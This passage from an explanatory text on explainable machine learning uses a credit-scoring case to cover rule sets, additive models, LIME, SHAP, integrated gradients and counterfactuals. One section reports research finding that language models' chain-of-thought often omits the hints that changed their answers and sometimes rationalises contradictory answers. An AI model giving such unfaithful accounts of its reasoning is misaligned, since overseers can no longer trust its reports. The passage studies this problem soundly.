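The toolkit's other method for explaining data, DIP-VAE (disentangled inferred prior variational autoencoder), learns new features from images. One neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a second rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes the numbers to be independent of one another, in the hope that each will capture one recognisable property, such as the lighting or the angle of a face. To interpret a number, a person changes it, watches how the rebuilt image changes and names the number accordingly.

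A feature's independence from the others does not guarantee that its name fits. Suppose one number tracks lighting, another tracks angle, and the two are independent and follow standard bell curves. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A suitable second network could rebuild the images equally well from these new numbers, but each one mixes lighting with angle. Arya and colleagues write only that the features "possibly" have a meaning. A developer who wants to rely on a feature's apparent meaning should check it against images that people have already labelled for that property. The method would be more useful to a bank for property photographs than for the FICO file, whose features already have names.

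### Documenting the source

Developers use documents such as datasheets or data cards to record some of the most important facts about a dataset that are not in the data itself. A useful one describes who collected the data and why, how they chose the people, what period the data covers, what every code means, what is missing, and which uses to avoid. For the FICO file, the most valuable entry would be how the company selected the applicants, because that would explain the even split between Good and Bad. Noting who is absent from the data also helps developers check for discrimination later.

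Documentation needs to give the dataset's version number, and it needs to be checked for errors itself. Feurer's cleaned file has fewer rows than the original, so two teams can both report results on "the FICO data" without using the same applicants. The two apparently reversed entries in the tutorial's data dictionary could do more damage, since a developer might build them into a model.

### Inspecting the training text of a language model

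Developers of large language models face the same tasks with collections of text too large for anyone to read in full, some containing trillions of *tokens* (words or parts of words). *TokenSmith* (2025) describes software for searching, inspecting and editing such text. Its search uses an index of short word sequences, so a developer can find every occurrence of a phrase without loading the whole collection into memory. This helps with tasks such as removing private information or duplicates.

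Exact search misses rewordings, so a search for "home equity line of credit" will not find "home equity credit line". *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that also finds approximate matches in trillion-token collections. The number of possible variants grows very quickly with phrase length, so the method uses statistical regularities of language to limit how many it considers. One purpose of such searches is to estimate how many test questions were already in the training text, since a model may have memorised the answers.

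An AI agent, meaning a model that runs software tools by itself, can now do some of the inspection. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an agent audits the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web text. Each document the agent reads counts toward a fixed limit, but counting documents and comparing websites do not, so it benefits from using statistics to find suspicious areas before it reads anything. Another tool identifies the language of each line, which could reveal a page labelled Slovak that is mostly in another language. The agent can also measure how much of the collection a proposed filter would catch, so a developer can spot a rule that would delete too much.

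These tools require access to the training text, so a bank that buys a language model can't use them if the seller keeps that text private.

### Which patterns a model will use

Exploring the data shows which patterns a model could learn, but not which ones it will use. Suppose two features always have the same value as each other in a bank's applicant data. One model could rely on the first feature and another on the second, and they would agree on every applicant in that data. They would disagree only on new applicants whose two values differed. No summary, plot or prototype from the original data could show which feature the bank's model relies on.

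Real features overlap less neatly, but the same problem arises. The tutorial's two-clause rule set uses only two of the 23 features. A reader might have guessed from a table of correlations that the risk score would matter, but not that the algorithm would leave out 21 other features. PCA is no more helpful, because it does not use the outcome column, and the direction in which applicants vary most may have little to do with repayment.

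Likewise, finding a passage in a language model's training text shows only that the model could have learned from it. Tracing a particular output back to training examples requires a trained model. A developer can also edit the text with a tool like *TokenSmith*, train again and compare the two models. The same experiment takes little computation for a small credit network, where the bank removes a column and retrains. But if the new model is just as accurate, the old one may still have used that column, because the remaining features can contain the same information.

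## Building a model that can be read directly

If a bank trains a model that its staff can read, they can see which patterns it uses, which they cannot learn from exploring the data. Depending on the type of model, they might look at a few rules, a set of curves, a table of points or a list of named concepts.

### Short rule sets

A rule set predicts Bad for any applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one clause. The order of the clauses does not matter, but in a decision list, a rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) cites a user study that measured the extra effort readers need to keep track of the earlier rules.

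The algorithm behind the credit tutorial's two-clause rule set comes from that paper. It first turns every feature into yes-or-no conditions, such as "risk score ≤ 72". The tutorial uses up to nine thresholds per feature, each in both directions, so 23 features produce as many as 414 conditions and almost 12 million combinations of three.

In IBM's toolkit, the algorithm looks for the rule set with the lowest value of

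errors ÷ n + Σ (λ₀ + λ₁ × number of conditions in the clause)

Here n is the number of training cases, the sum runs over the clauses, λ₀ is the penalty for each clause and λ₁ is the penalty for each condition. A Bad applicant who matches no clause counts as one error. A Good applicant counts as one error for every clause they match, because the developer would have to remove each of those clauses to correct the mistake.

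Suppose there are 1,000 cases, both costs are 0.001, and no Good applicant satisfies more than one clause.

| Rule set | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clauses of three conditions | 280 | 0.280 | 2 × 0.004 = 0.008 | 0.288 |
| Ten clauses of four conditions | 265 | 0.265 | 10 × 0.005 = 0.050 | 0.315 |

The short rule set has the lower total even though it makes 15 more errors. The long one would need fewer than 238 errors to beat it. If the developer lowered both penalties to 0.0001, the long rule set would have the lower total, at 0.2700 against 0.2808.

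The same arithmetic reproduces the tutorial's result. Its rule set misclassified 28.04% of the training applicants, an error of 0.2804. The two clauses, with two conditions each, add a total of 0.006, giving the 0.2864 that the program printed in its last round.

For an applicant with both values on file, those two clauses are equivalent to a rule with one condition fewer: "Bad if the risk score is 72 or lower, or if it is 75 or lower and there are at most 17 satisfactory accounts". But a Good applicant with a low score and few accounts would satisfy both clauses of the shorter rule and count as two errors. Removing a condition makes up for only about seven extra errors, which probably explains why the algorithm kept the longer form.

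No computer could try every combination of 12 million clauses, so the algorithm creates clauses as it needs them. This technique, *column generation*, has three steps:

1. **Solve.** Find the best mix of clauses from a small pool, allowing fractions of a clause because that makes the problem much easier. The solution also gives each Bad applicant a price, which is the amount that catching or missing that person adds to the total.
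2. **Price.** Look for a new clause that would lower the total. Its value is the number of Good applicants it catches divided by n, minus the prices of the Bad applicants it catches, plus λ₀ and λ₁ for each condition. A negative value means an improvement.
3. **Repeat.** Add the new clause to the pool and solve again, until the search finds no clause with a negative value.

The algorithm then picks whole clauses from the final pool. In the example with 1,000 cases, each Bad applicant whom no clause in the pool catches has a weight of 0.001. A three-condition clause that catches 60 such Bad applicants and 20 Good ones has a value of 0.020 − 0.060 + 0.004 = −0.036, so the algorithm adds it to the pool. Another three-condition clause catches 12 such Bad applicants and 10 Good ones. Its value is 0.010 − 0.012 + 0.004 = 0.002, so the algorithm leaves it out.

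Dash and colleagues ran the pricing step on an integer-programming solver, which is software for optimising whole-number choices. On small datasets, the solver can prove that no improving clause remains. Arya and colleagues replaced it with a *beam search*, which builds clauses one condition at a time and keeps only the most promising few. Toolkit users therefore don't need to buy a solver, but they lose the proof and some accuracy. According to the AI Explainability 360 tutorial, the solver version is close to 72% accurate on the credit data, with slightly more complex rules, while the toolkit's version is 69.7% accurate.

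A rule set can also mislead people about the features it leaves out. In the blog post *Model explanations via column generation*, Nair predicts that the algorithm will choose more or less arbitrarily between two highly correlated features. A feature's absence from the rules therefore doesn't show that it is unrelated to repayment.

### Additive models and scorecards

A *generalised additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

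g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is the curve for one feature and β₀ is a starting value. For a Good-or-Bad outcome, g converts the probability of Good into log-odds, so that the sum can be any number. A reader can plot every curve and see how the prediction changes with each feature.

The best-known modern version is the *explainable boosting machine*, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released as part of a free Microsoft toolkit (*InterpretML*, 2019). It fits a very small decision tree to one feature, fits the next tree to another feature to correct some of the remaining error, and cycles through all the features many times. A feature's curve is the sum of its trees. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) explains that the order of the features does not matter because each tree makes only a tiny correction.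 The algorithm can also add terms for pairs of features. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) argues that the model remains readable with these terms because a person can view each one as a heatmap.

The credit tutorial's logistic regression is also an additive model. Its 36 terms involve only 14 features, so a reader can look at 14 plots instead of 36 separate terms. It classified 72.6% of the test applicants correctly, compared with 72.2% for the neural network. One plot shows that most of the benefit of a long credit history comes as the average account age rises from 52 to 84 months. The four steps in that range together add 0.77 to the log-odds of a Good rating, which more than doubles the odds if nothing else changes.

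A *scorecard* turns such curves into whole-number points that a person can add up by hand. A sparse scorecard uses only a few features. Multiplying the tutorial's four steps by ten, rounding, and leaving out a smaller straight-line term gives this part of a scorecard:

| Average account age (months) | Points |
|---|---|
| 52 or less | 0 |
| 53 to 61 | 4 |
| 62 to 76 | 5 |
| 77 to 84 | 6 |
| 85 or more | 8 |

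Applicant 1272, whose accounts average 52 months old, gets none of these points. Rounding can change decisions close to the pass mark, so the developer should test the finished scorecard as well as the model it came from.

FICO warned that credit scores built by machine learning without expert constraints would probably create systemic risk, confuse the market and be opaque to consumers. It recommended using machine learning to help experts build explainable scores faster. FICO sells such scores, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

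### Concept bottlenecks

Rules and curves work for features that already have names, which the pixels in a photograph lack. A *concept-bottleneck* network first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such networks to identify birds from concepts such as wing colour, and to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from signs that radiologists look for. The networks' accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks.

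If a bank used property photographs to help value homes, the concepts might include a damaged roof or an extra storey. A surveyor who saw that the network had wrongly reported roof damage could correct that concept and get a new valuation. Ordinary networks don't allow this kind of correction. However, somebody has to do the extra work of labelling the concepts in the training photographs.

Concept scores can also carry information that the concepts' names don't describe, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. For example, the difference between a roof-damage score of 0.31 and one of 0.33 might encode something about the neighbourhood, which the second part of the network could then use. Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of this leakage but can lower accuracy.

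### The FICO challenge

IBM's team won the FICO challenge with two rules, each with three conditions. According to Arya and colleagues, the rules were right for 72% of applicants, while the best model of any kind reached about 74%. Always predicting Bad would be right for 52%, so the rules improved on that baseline by 20 percentage points, compared with about 22 for the best model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) attributes the dataset's even split between good and bad outcomes to sampling.

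The data scientists who judged the entries for FICO had to work out each model's predictions from its global and local explanations. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%.

This test strongly favours short rule sets. Anyone with the two rules can work out each prediction exactly in a few seconds, while someone with a list of important features from a neural network has to estimate. Arya and colleagues conclude that people working under time pressure may prefer a directly interpretable model. The contest supports the narrower claim that such a model's predictions are easy to work out. FICO did not release the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large the advantage was.

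A team that included Cynthia Rudin of Duke University also entered a readable model. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as matching the accuracy of other models. The summary in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* says this broke the rules, because the goal was to build a complicated black box and then explain it. But FICO's announcement mentions only accuracy and explainability as goals, and the winning entry was readable too.

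### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should not use a black box with a separate explanation when a readable model would do. One reason is that the explanation may not be faithful to the black box. If it matched perfectly, the explanation could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the person affected may not know which group they are in.

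Even a surrogate that agrees with the original model on every case may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS might never have used race directly.

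Complexity also causes data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did.

The most contested part of the argument is Rudin's claim that interpretability does not necessarily reduce accuracy. She limited the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a credit file. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

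The usual reply is that some patterns don't fit into a readable form. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models stay competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features. For example, high credit use might be risky only for people who also have new accounts and several recent inquiries. An additive model with pair terms can't fully represent this three-way pattern. A rule set can, but it needs many clauses to cover many such patterns.

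Dash and colleagues' results show how large rule sets can grow. They measured complexity as the number of clauses plus the number of conditions, so the winning FICO model scores 8. When they tuned their algorithm for accuracy on census data, the average complexity was 88 and the accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 84.7% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On sensor data, the complexity was about 124. Few people could hold such a rule set in mind, and it was still less accurate than the forest. On bank-marketing data, however, rule sets with a complexity of about 10 beat the forest, by 90.0% to 88.7%.

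More recent comparisons on tabular data give the black boxes a clearer lead. In *TabArena* (2025), which ranks models using the Elo system from chess, the tuned explainable boosting machine scored 1,292, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM, a popular method that combines many trees. A gap of 240 points means that LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 80% of datasets. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine as comparable in accuracy to leading black-box models, but the TabArena rankings do not support this as a general rule.

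Since then, *tabular foundation models* have taken the lead. These are neural networks trained on very many tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces October 2026 rankings of 41 methods on 142 datasets, in which such models fill the top places and an untuned linear model comes last. In lending, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that one such model, TabPFN-3, ranked borrowers by risk better than the tree-based method CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets.

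A model can outrank another by a tiny margin, however. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.8440 for the best foundation model. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to process data from 88,413 people, while the foundation model took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor. A bank might reasonably choose the readable model despite a score 0.001 lower.

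Benchmarks like these also use fixed datasets, so they do not test Rudin's claim that readable models help people improve the data. They don't help much in choosing a readable model either. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were one of the two best methods for predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best for classification, which is the task in the credit case. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

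Rudin was right that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't inevitable, but developers can no longer assume that it is negligible on tabular data. They can sensibly test for it by training both an interpretable model and a black-box model on the same data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and moving through additive models to more complex ones, measuring the gain at each step. On the FICO data, the best entry makes about 20 more correct decisions per 1,000 applicants than the two-rule model. The bank then has to decide whether that gain is worth more than a model that its staff, regulator and customers can check.

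The choice may become less stark. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a foundation model that predicts by taking a weighted average of earlier cases' outcomes, so a reader can see how much each case counted. The paper also cites GAMformer, a 2024 model that produces the curves of an additive model in one pass. Seeing the average only partly explains a prediction, because a neural network sets the weights.

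### Models that state their own reasons

TED, which learns from reasons written by past loan officers, avoids the problem of readability by predicting a reason along with each outcome. The developer labels each training case with an outcome and a reason, and can combine the two into one category, such as "Bad, too much existing debt". An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the combined category, and the program splits each prediction back into an outcome and a reason.

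The reasons can be more natural than a list of feature values. In the artificial staff-retention data, an employee might be at risk of leaving because of uncompetitive pay. The manager sees that one familiar phrase, although what counts as uncompetitive can depend on the employee's job, organisation and length of service.

However, TED predicts the reason an expert would probably have given, and the classifier may have based its answer on other features. In ISO/IEC's terms, the reason is a justification but not necessarily a rationale. This problem can't show up in the artificial data, because fixed rules produced both the outcomes and the reasons. Real loan officers may write down a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds, and TED would learn to repeat it.

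The reasoning a language model writes before its answer raises the same doubt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, did better, but their reasoning still often omitted what had influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer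 on average, so detail is not a sign that reasoning is faithful.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without giving them hints. They asked a model whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Sometimes it answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. They found this kind of rationalisation in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

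The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because the experiments measured different failures. A model can answer paired questions consistently and still not mention a hint that changed its answer. Both experiments used models that are now old, so a bank should test its own model. It could add an irrelevant note to a loan file, such as a branch manager's opinion of the applicant, and check whether the recommendation changes and whether the reasoning mentions the note. A model that passes might still omit other influences from its reasoning, since the test covers only the one the bank added.

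### Language models built to be readable inside

Some researchers try to make a language model's internal computation readable, so that people need not rely on the model's written account of it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero. A weight is the strength of a connection between two parts of a network, so each neuron in these models had only a few connections. A neuron in an ordinary model may connect to thousands of others, which makes its contribution hard to follow.

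The team then wrote simple tasks and, for each one, removed every unneeded part of the model. This left a *circuit*, a small group of connected parts that does the task. Many of the neurons in these circuits matched concepts that people recognise, and the few connections between them were easy to interpret.

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made it easier to read but less capable. Larger models offered a better balance between readability and capability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a widely used language model has. They also report early signs that the method could help explain existing models, which would be more useful to a bank that has already bought one.

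*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain individual weights without choosing a task first. For each weight, the method collects relevant passages of text and gives them to another language model, which proposes descriptions of what they have in common. The highest-scoring description becomes the explanation of that weight.

Nobody could describe millions of weights by hand, so a language model has to write the explanations, and those need checking too. A directly interpretable credit model does not have this problem, since a loan officer can check two rules against an application without help. A sparse language model is easier to study than an ordinary one, but reading it still takes specialists with software.

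## Explaining a model after it is trained

The credit tutorial's neural network has no rules or curves to read, so a bank that wants to know why the network rejected applicant 1272 needs a post-hoc method. Such a method may return scores for the applicant's features, changes that would reverse the decision, a simpler model to read instead, or the training records behind the prediction. These methods all depend on choices, such as which value stands for a missing feature, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same decision.

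### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based it on the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost like a straight line close to one case. For a loan applicant, it works as follows:

1. Create several thousand artificial applicants by randomly changing the values in the real record.
2. Run the model on each of them.
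3. Give more weight to those that are closer to the real applicant.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The last step minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the original model's output for artificial applicant z, g(z) is the linear model's output, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using too many features. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance from the real applicant and σ is the *kernel width*. With a width of 2, an artificial applicant at distance 1 has a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 4 has a weight of 0.02.

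LIME can reveal faults that a model's test accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a model that classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on the test set. The model relied partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of which were about atheism. Anyone reading the explanation could see that the model would fail on messages from other sources.

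Explanation time depends mainly on how long the model takes to make a prediction. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a model of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain an image network.

LIME's samples are random, so two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting of the samples to make LIME fairly robust to this noise. However, *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, using 1,000 samples and asking for the top five features each time, and found that it selected only three features consistently.

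LIME's explanations vary less between runs when it uses more samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 5,000 samples to explain income predictions for 120 people. The typical correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.944, where 1 means identical rankings, and the top three features usually stayed the same. A bank could run LIME several times and report only the features that keep appearing.

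Running LIME repeatedly doesn't show which kernel width to use. Suppose LIME explains the tutorial's two-clause rule set for applicant 1272, who has a risk score of 65 and 17 satisfactory accounts. A very narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to artificial applicants whose risk scores are also well below the threshold. The rule set rates all of them Bad, so LIME gives the risk score a coefficient near zero. A wider kernel also gives weight to some artificial applicants above the threshold, and the risk score then matters. *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that even a slight change in width can alter the coefficients greatly, and nobody knows the true local importance that would show which width is right.

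A linear model may also fit badly at any width. In Patel's experiment, it typically accounted for about 55% of the weighted variation in the original model's outputs. In a fifth of the explanations, it accounted for less than half. A lender should therefore check this percentage before passing on the coefficients.

### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a prediction among features. SHAP uses a method that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part.

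Suppose a model predicts a 0.10 risk of default for an applicant with moderate card use and no recent credit inquiry. Heavy card use alone would raise the predicted risk to 0.30, a recent inquiry alone would raise it to 0.20, and both together would raise it to 0.60. How much of the 0.50 increase is attributed to each feature depends on which one is added first, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both orders.

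| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Alone, the two features add 0.20 and 0.10. They add another 0.20 only when they occur together, and the method splits this equally between them. Card use therefore has a contribution of 0.30, but if the applicant used the card less, the risk would fall by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20. A Shapley value is a share of the prediction, so it does not show what would happen if one feature changed.

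For M features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. With two features, both weights are one half, as in the table.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula has three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value. *Missingness* means that an absent feature scores zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score cannot fall. The proof shows that the formula is unique only for a given way of calculating v(S), and most disputes about SHAP are about how to calculate it.

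The exact calculation soon becomes slow because each added feature doubles the number of combinations. The 23 features in the FICO file have more than eight million. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic version, evaluates a sample of combinations and estimates all the scores together with a weighted regression. In Patel's experiment this took about 2.5 seconds per explanation, and rankings from different runs had a correlation of 0.997, which made it steadier than LIME. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP gives exact values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the tree depth, which is far slower than doubling with each feature.

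SHAP scores can depend on how a developer prepares the data, even when their noise is low. Patel grouped ages into bands before passing them to an unchanged model. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of people, but the SHAP score for age shifted by more than its usual noise for roughly half or more. The top three features typically stayed the same, so a short list of reasons would have changed less than a statement of exactly how much age mattered.

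### Correlated features

The example requires predictions for applicants with heavy card use but no inquiry, and for applicants with an inquiry but no heavy card use. If half of a bank's past applicants have both features and half have neither, the model was not trained on either kind of applicant. Two common ways to calculate v(S) from the bank's data then give different answers.

*Interventional* Shapley values keep the known features and fill in the rest from randomly chosen past applicants, ignoring any correlation between the two. If only A is known, half of those applicants have B, so the average output is (0.60 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.45. *Conditional* Shapley values average only over past applicants who share the known features. Everyone with A also has B, so the average is 0.60.

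| Method | Nothing known | Only A known | Only B known | Both known | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline values | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Interventional | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Conditional | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The model and applicant are the same in every row. The interventional scores are half as large as the original ones because the comparison is now with the average past applicant, whose predicted risk is 0.35. The conditional scores are equal because either feature reveals the other.

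Conditional Shapley values can even give credit to a feature that the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model that returns its first feature. If the second feature matches the first 80% of the time and both equal 1, the conditional scores are 0.35 for the first feature and 0.15 for the second, whereas the second feature's interventional score is zero.

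Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value. Following each ranking, they then changed up to ten features, one at a time, to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because it did not lead them to change features the model ignored.

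In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional one, because the model used a few genes from correlated groups and left out others that also mattered. Interventional values are usually the better choice for a bank that has to explain its own model's decision, though a scientist who uses a model to learn about the world may prefer conditional ones.

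Neither version makes rankings of near-duplicate features stable. Equally accurate models can rely on either feature, so a ranking that is faithful to each model will change when the bank retrains, and one that stays the same will be wrong about some of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. When the effects of two correlated features differed by 0.10, their order flipped at a rate of 0.479 with one version of SHAP and 0.337 with another, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

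Banks can reduce the problem by treating related features as a group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* does this to find reasons for a refusal. The method compares the refused applicant with applicants who passed, swaps whole blocks of related features between them, and takes the block with the largest average Shapley value as the leading candidate reason. A block's value does not generally equal the sum of its features' separate values, so the method has to calculate it directly. It doesn't check whether the records created by swapping are plausible.

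*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) removes lower-ranked features that are highly correlated with others, but keeps all of the original top ten. This makes the feature ranking easier to read, but the explanation then describes a new model trained on fewer features.

A more basic objection applies even when the features are independent. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both features are 1, the first alone determines the output, but SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives the second 0.25.

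The arithmetic is correct. Adding the first feature raises the average output by 0.25 in one order and lowers it by 0.25 in the other, so its contributions cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues consider this a flaw in how SHAP defines v(S) and propose a definition based on logic. At the least, the example shows that a bank cannot take a SHAP score of zero as proof that a feature played no part in a decision.

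### Integrated gradients

A gradient can miss an important feature if the network's output has levelled off. Suppose predicted risk rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. For an applicant with a value of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the feature accounts for all of the predicted risk.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a starting point to the actual input. The starting point holds a baseline value for every feature. The score for feature i is

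(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where x is the applicant, x′ is the starting point, F is the network and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in risk.

A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The scores should add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends of the line, so a developer can check the total and use more points if it is off. The method is white-box, meaning it needs access to the model's internals, so a bank can run it on its own model but usually not on one it reaches over the internet.

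The starting point affects the result as much as the path does. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, for an input where both are 1. Starting from (0, 0), each feature scores ½. Starting from (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. If the features were heavy card use and a recent inquiry, the first result would compare the applicant with someone who had neither, and the second with someone who used the card heavily but had no recent inquiry. Both results are correct, so the bank has to say which comparison it made.

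For images, developers often start integrated gradients from a black picture. Any black pixel in the image being explained then scores zero, even if the network used it to recognise a black object. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how well integrated gradients identified the pixels an image network depended on. The score was 0.156 when starting from a black picture, 0.272 from one in the average colour and 0.304 from a blurred copy. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) links this problem to the broader question of what it means for a feature to be missing.

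A loan file has no equivalent of a black picture to use as a starting point. Setting every feature to zero would describe an applicant with a risk score of 0, which is far outside the data. If the developer has put the features on a common scale centred on the average, zero describes an average applicant. A typical approved applicant might be a better starting point for explaining a rejection, because the feature scores would then explain the gap between rejection and approval.

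### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which produced applicant 1272's three changes, identifies two sets of features. The *pertinent positives* are enough for the prediction, and the *pertinent negatives* have to be absent because adding them would change it. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. One of its examples is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, who probably has flu. The cough, cold and fever are the pertinent positives, and sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives because they would suggest pneumonia.

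To find a pertinent negative, CEM looks for a change δ to the input x that minimises

c × L(x + δ) + β Σ|δⱼ| + Σδⱼ² + γ × R(x + δ)

L is large while the prediction stays the same, so the first term pushes the search towards a different decision. The second and third terms keep the change small, and the second also keeps most features unchanged. R is large for unrealistic inputs, which CEM detects with a second network trained to rebuild ordinary cases. The numbers c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms. The search uses gradients and can take thousands of steps for one applicant.

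Counterfactual explanations pursue a similar goal with fewer parts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed minimising

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x′ is the altered applicant, y′ is the desired output, d is the distance between the altered and real applicants, and λ sets how strongly the search insists on the desired output. The distance formula matters because it decides whether one large change counts as better than three small ones.

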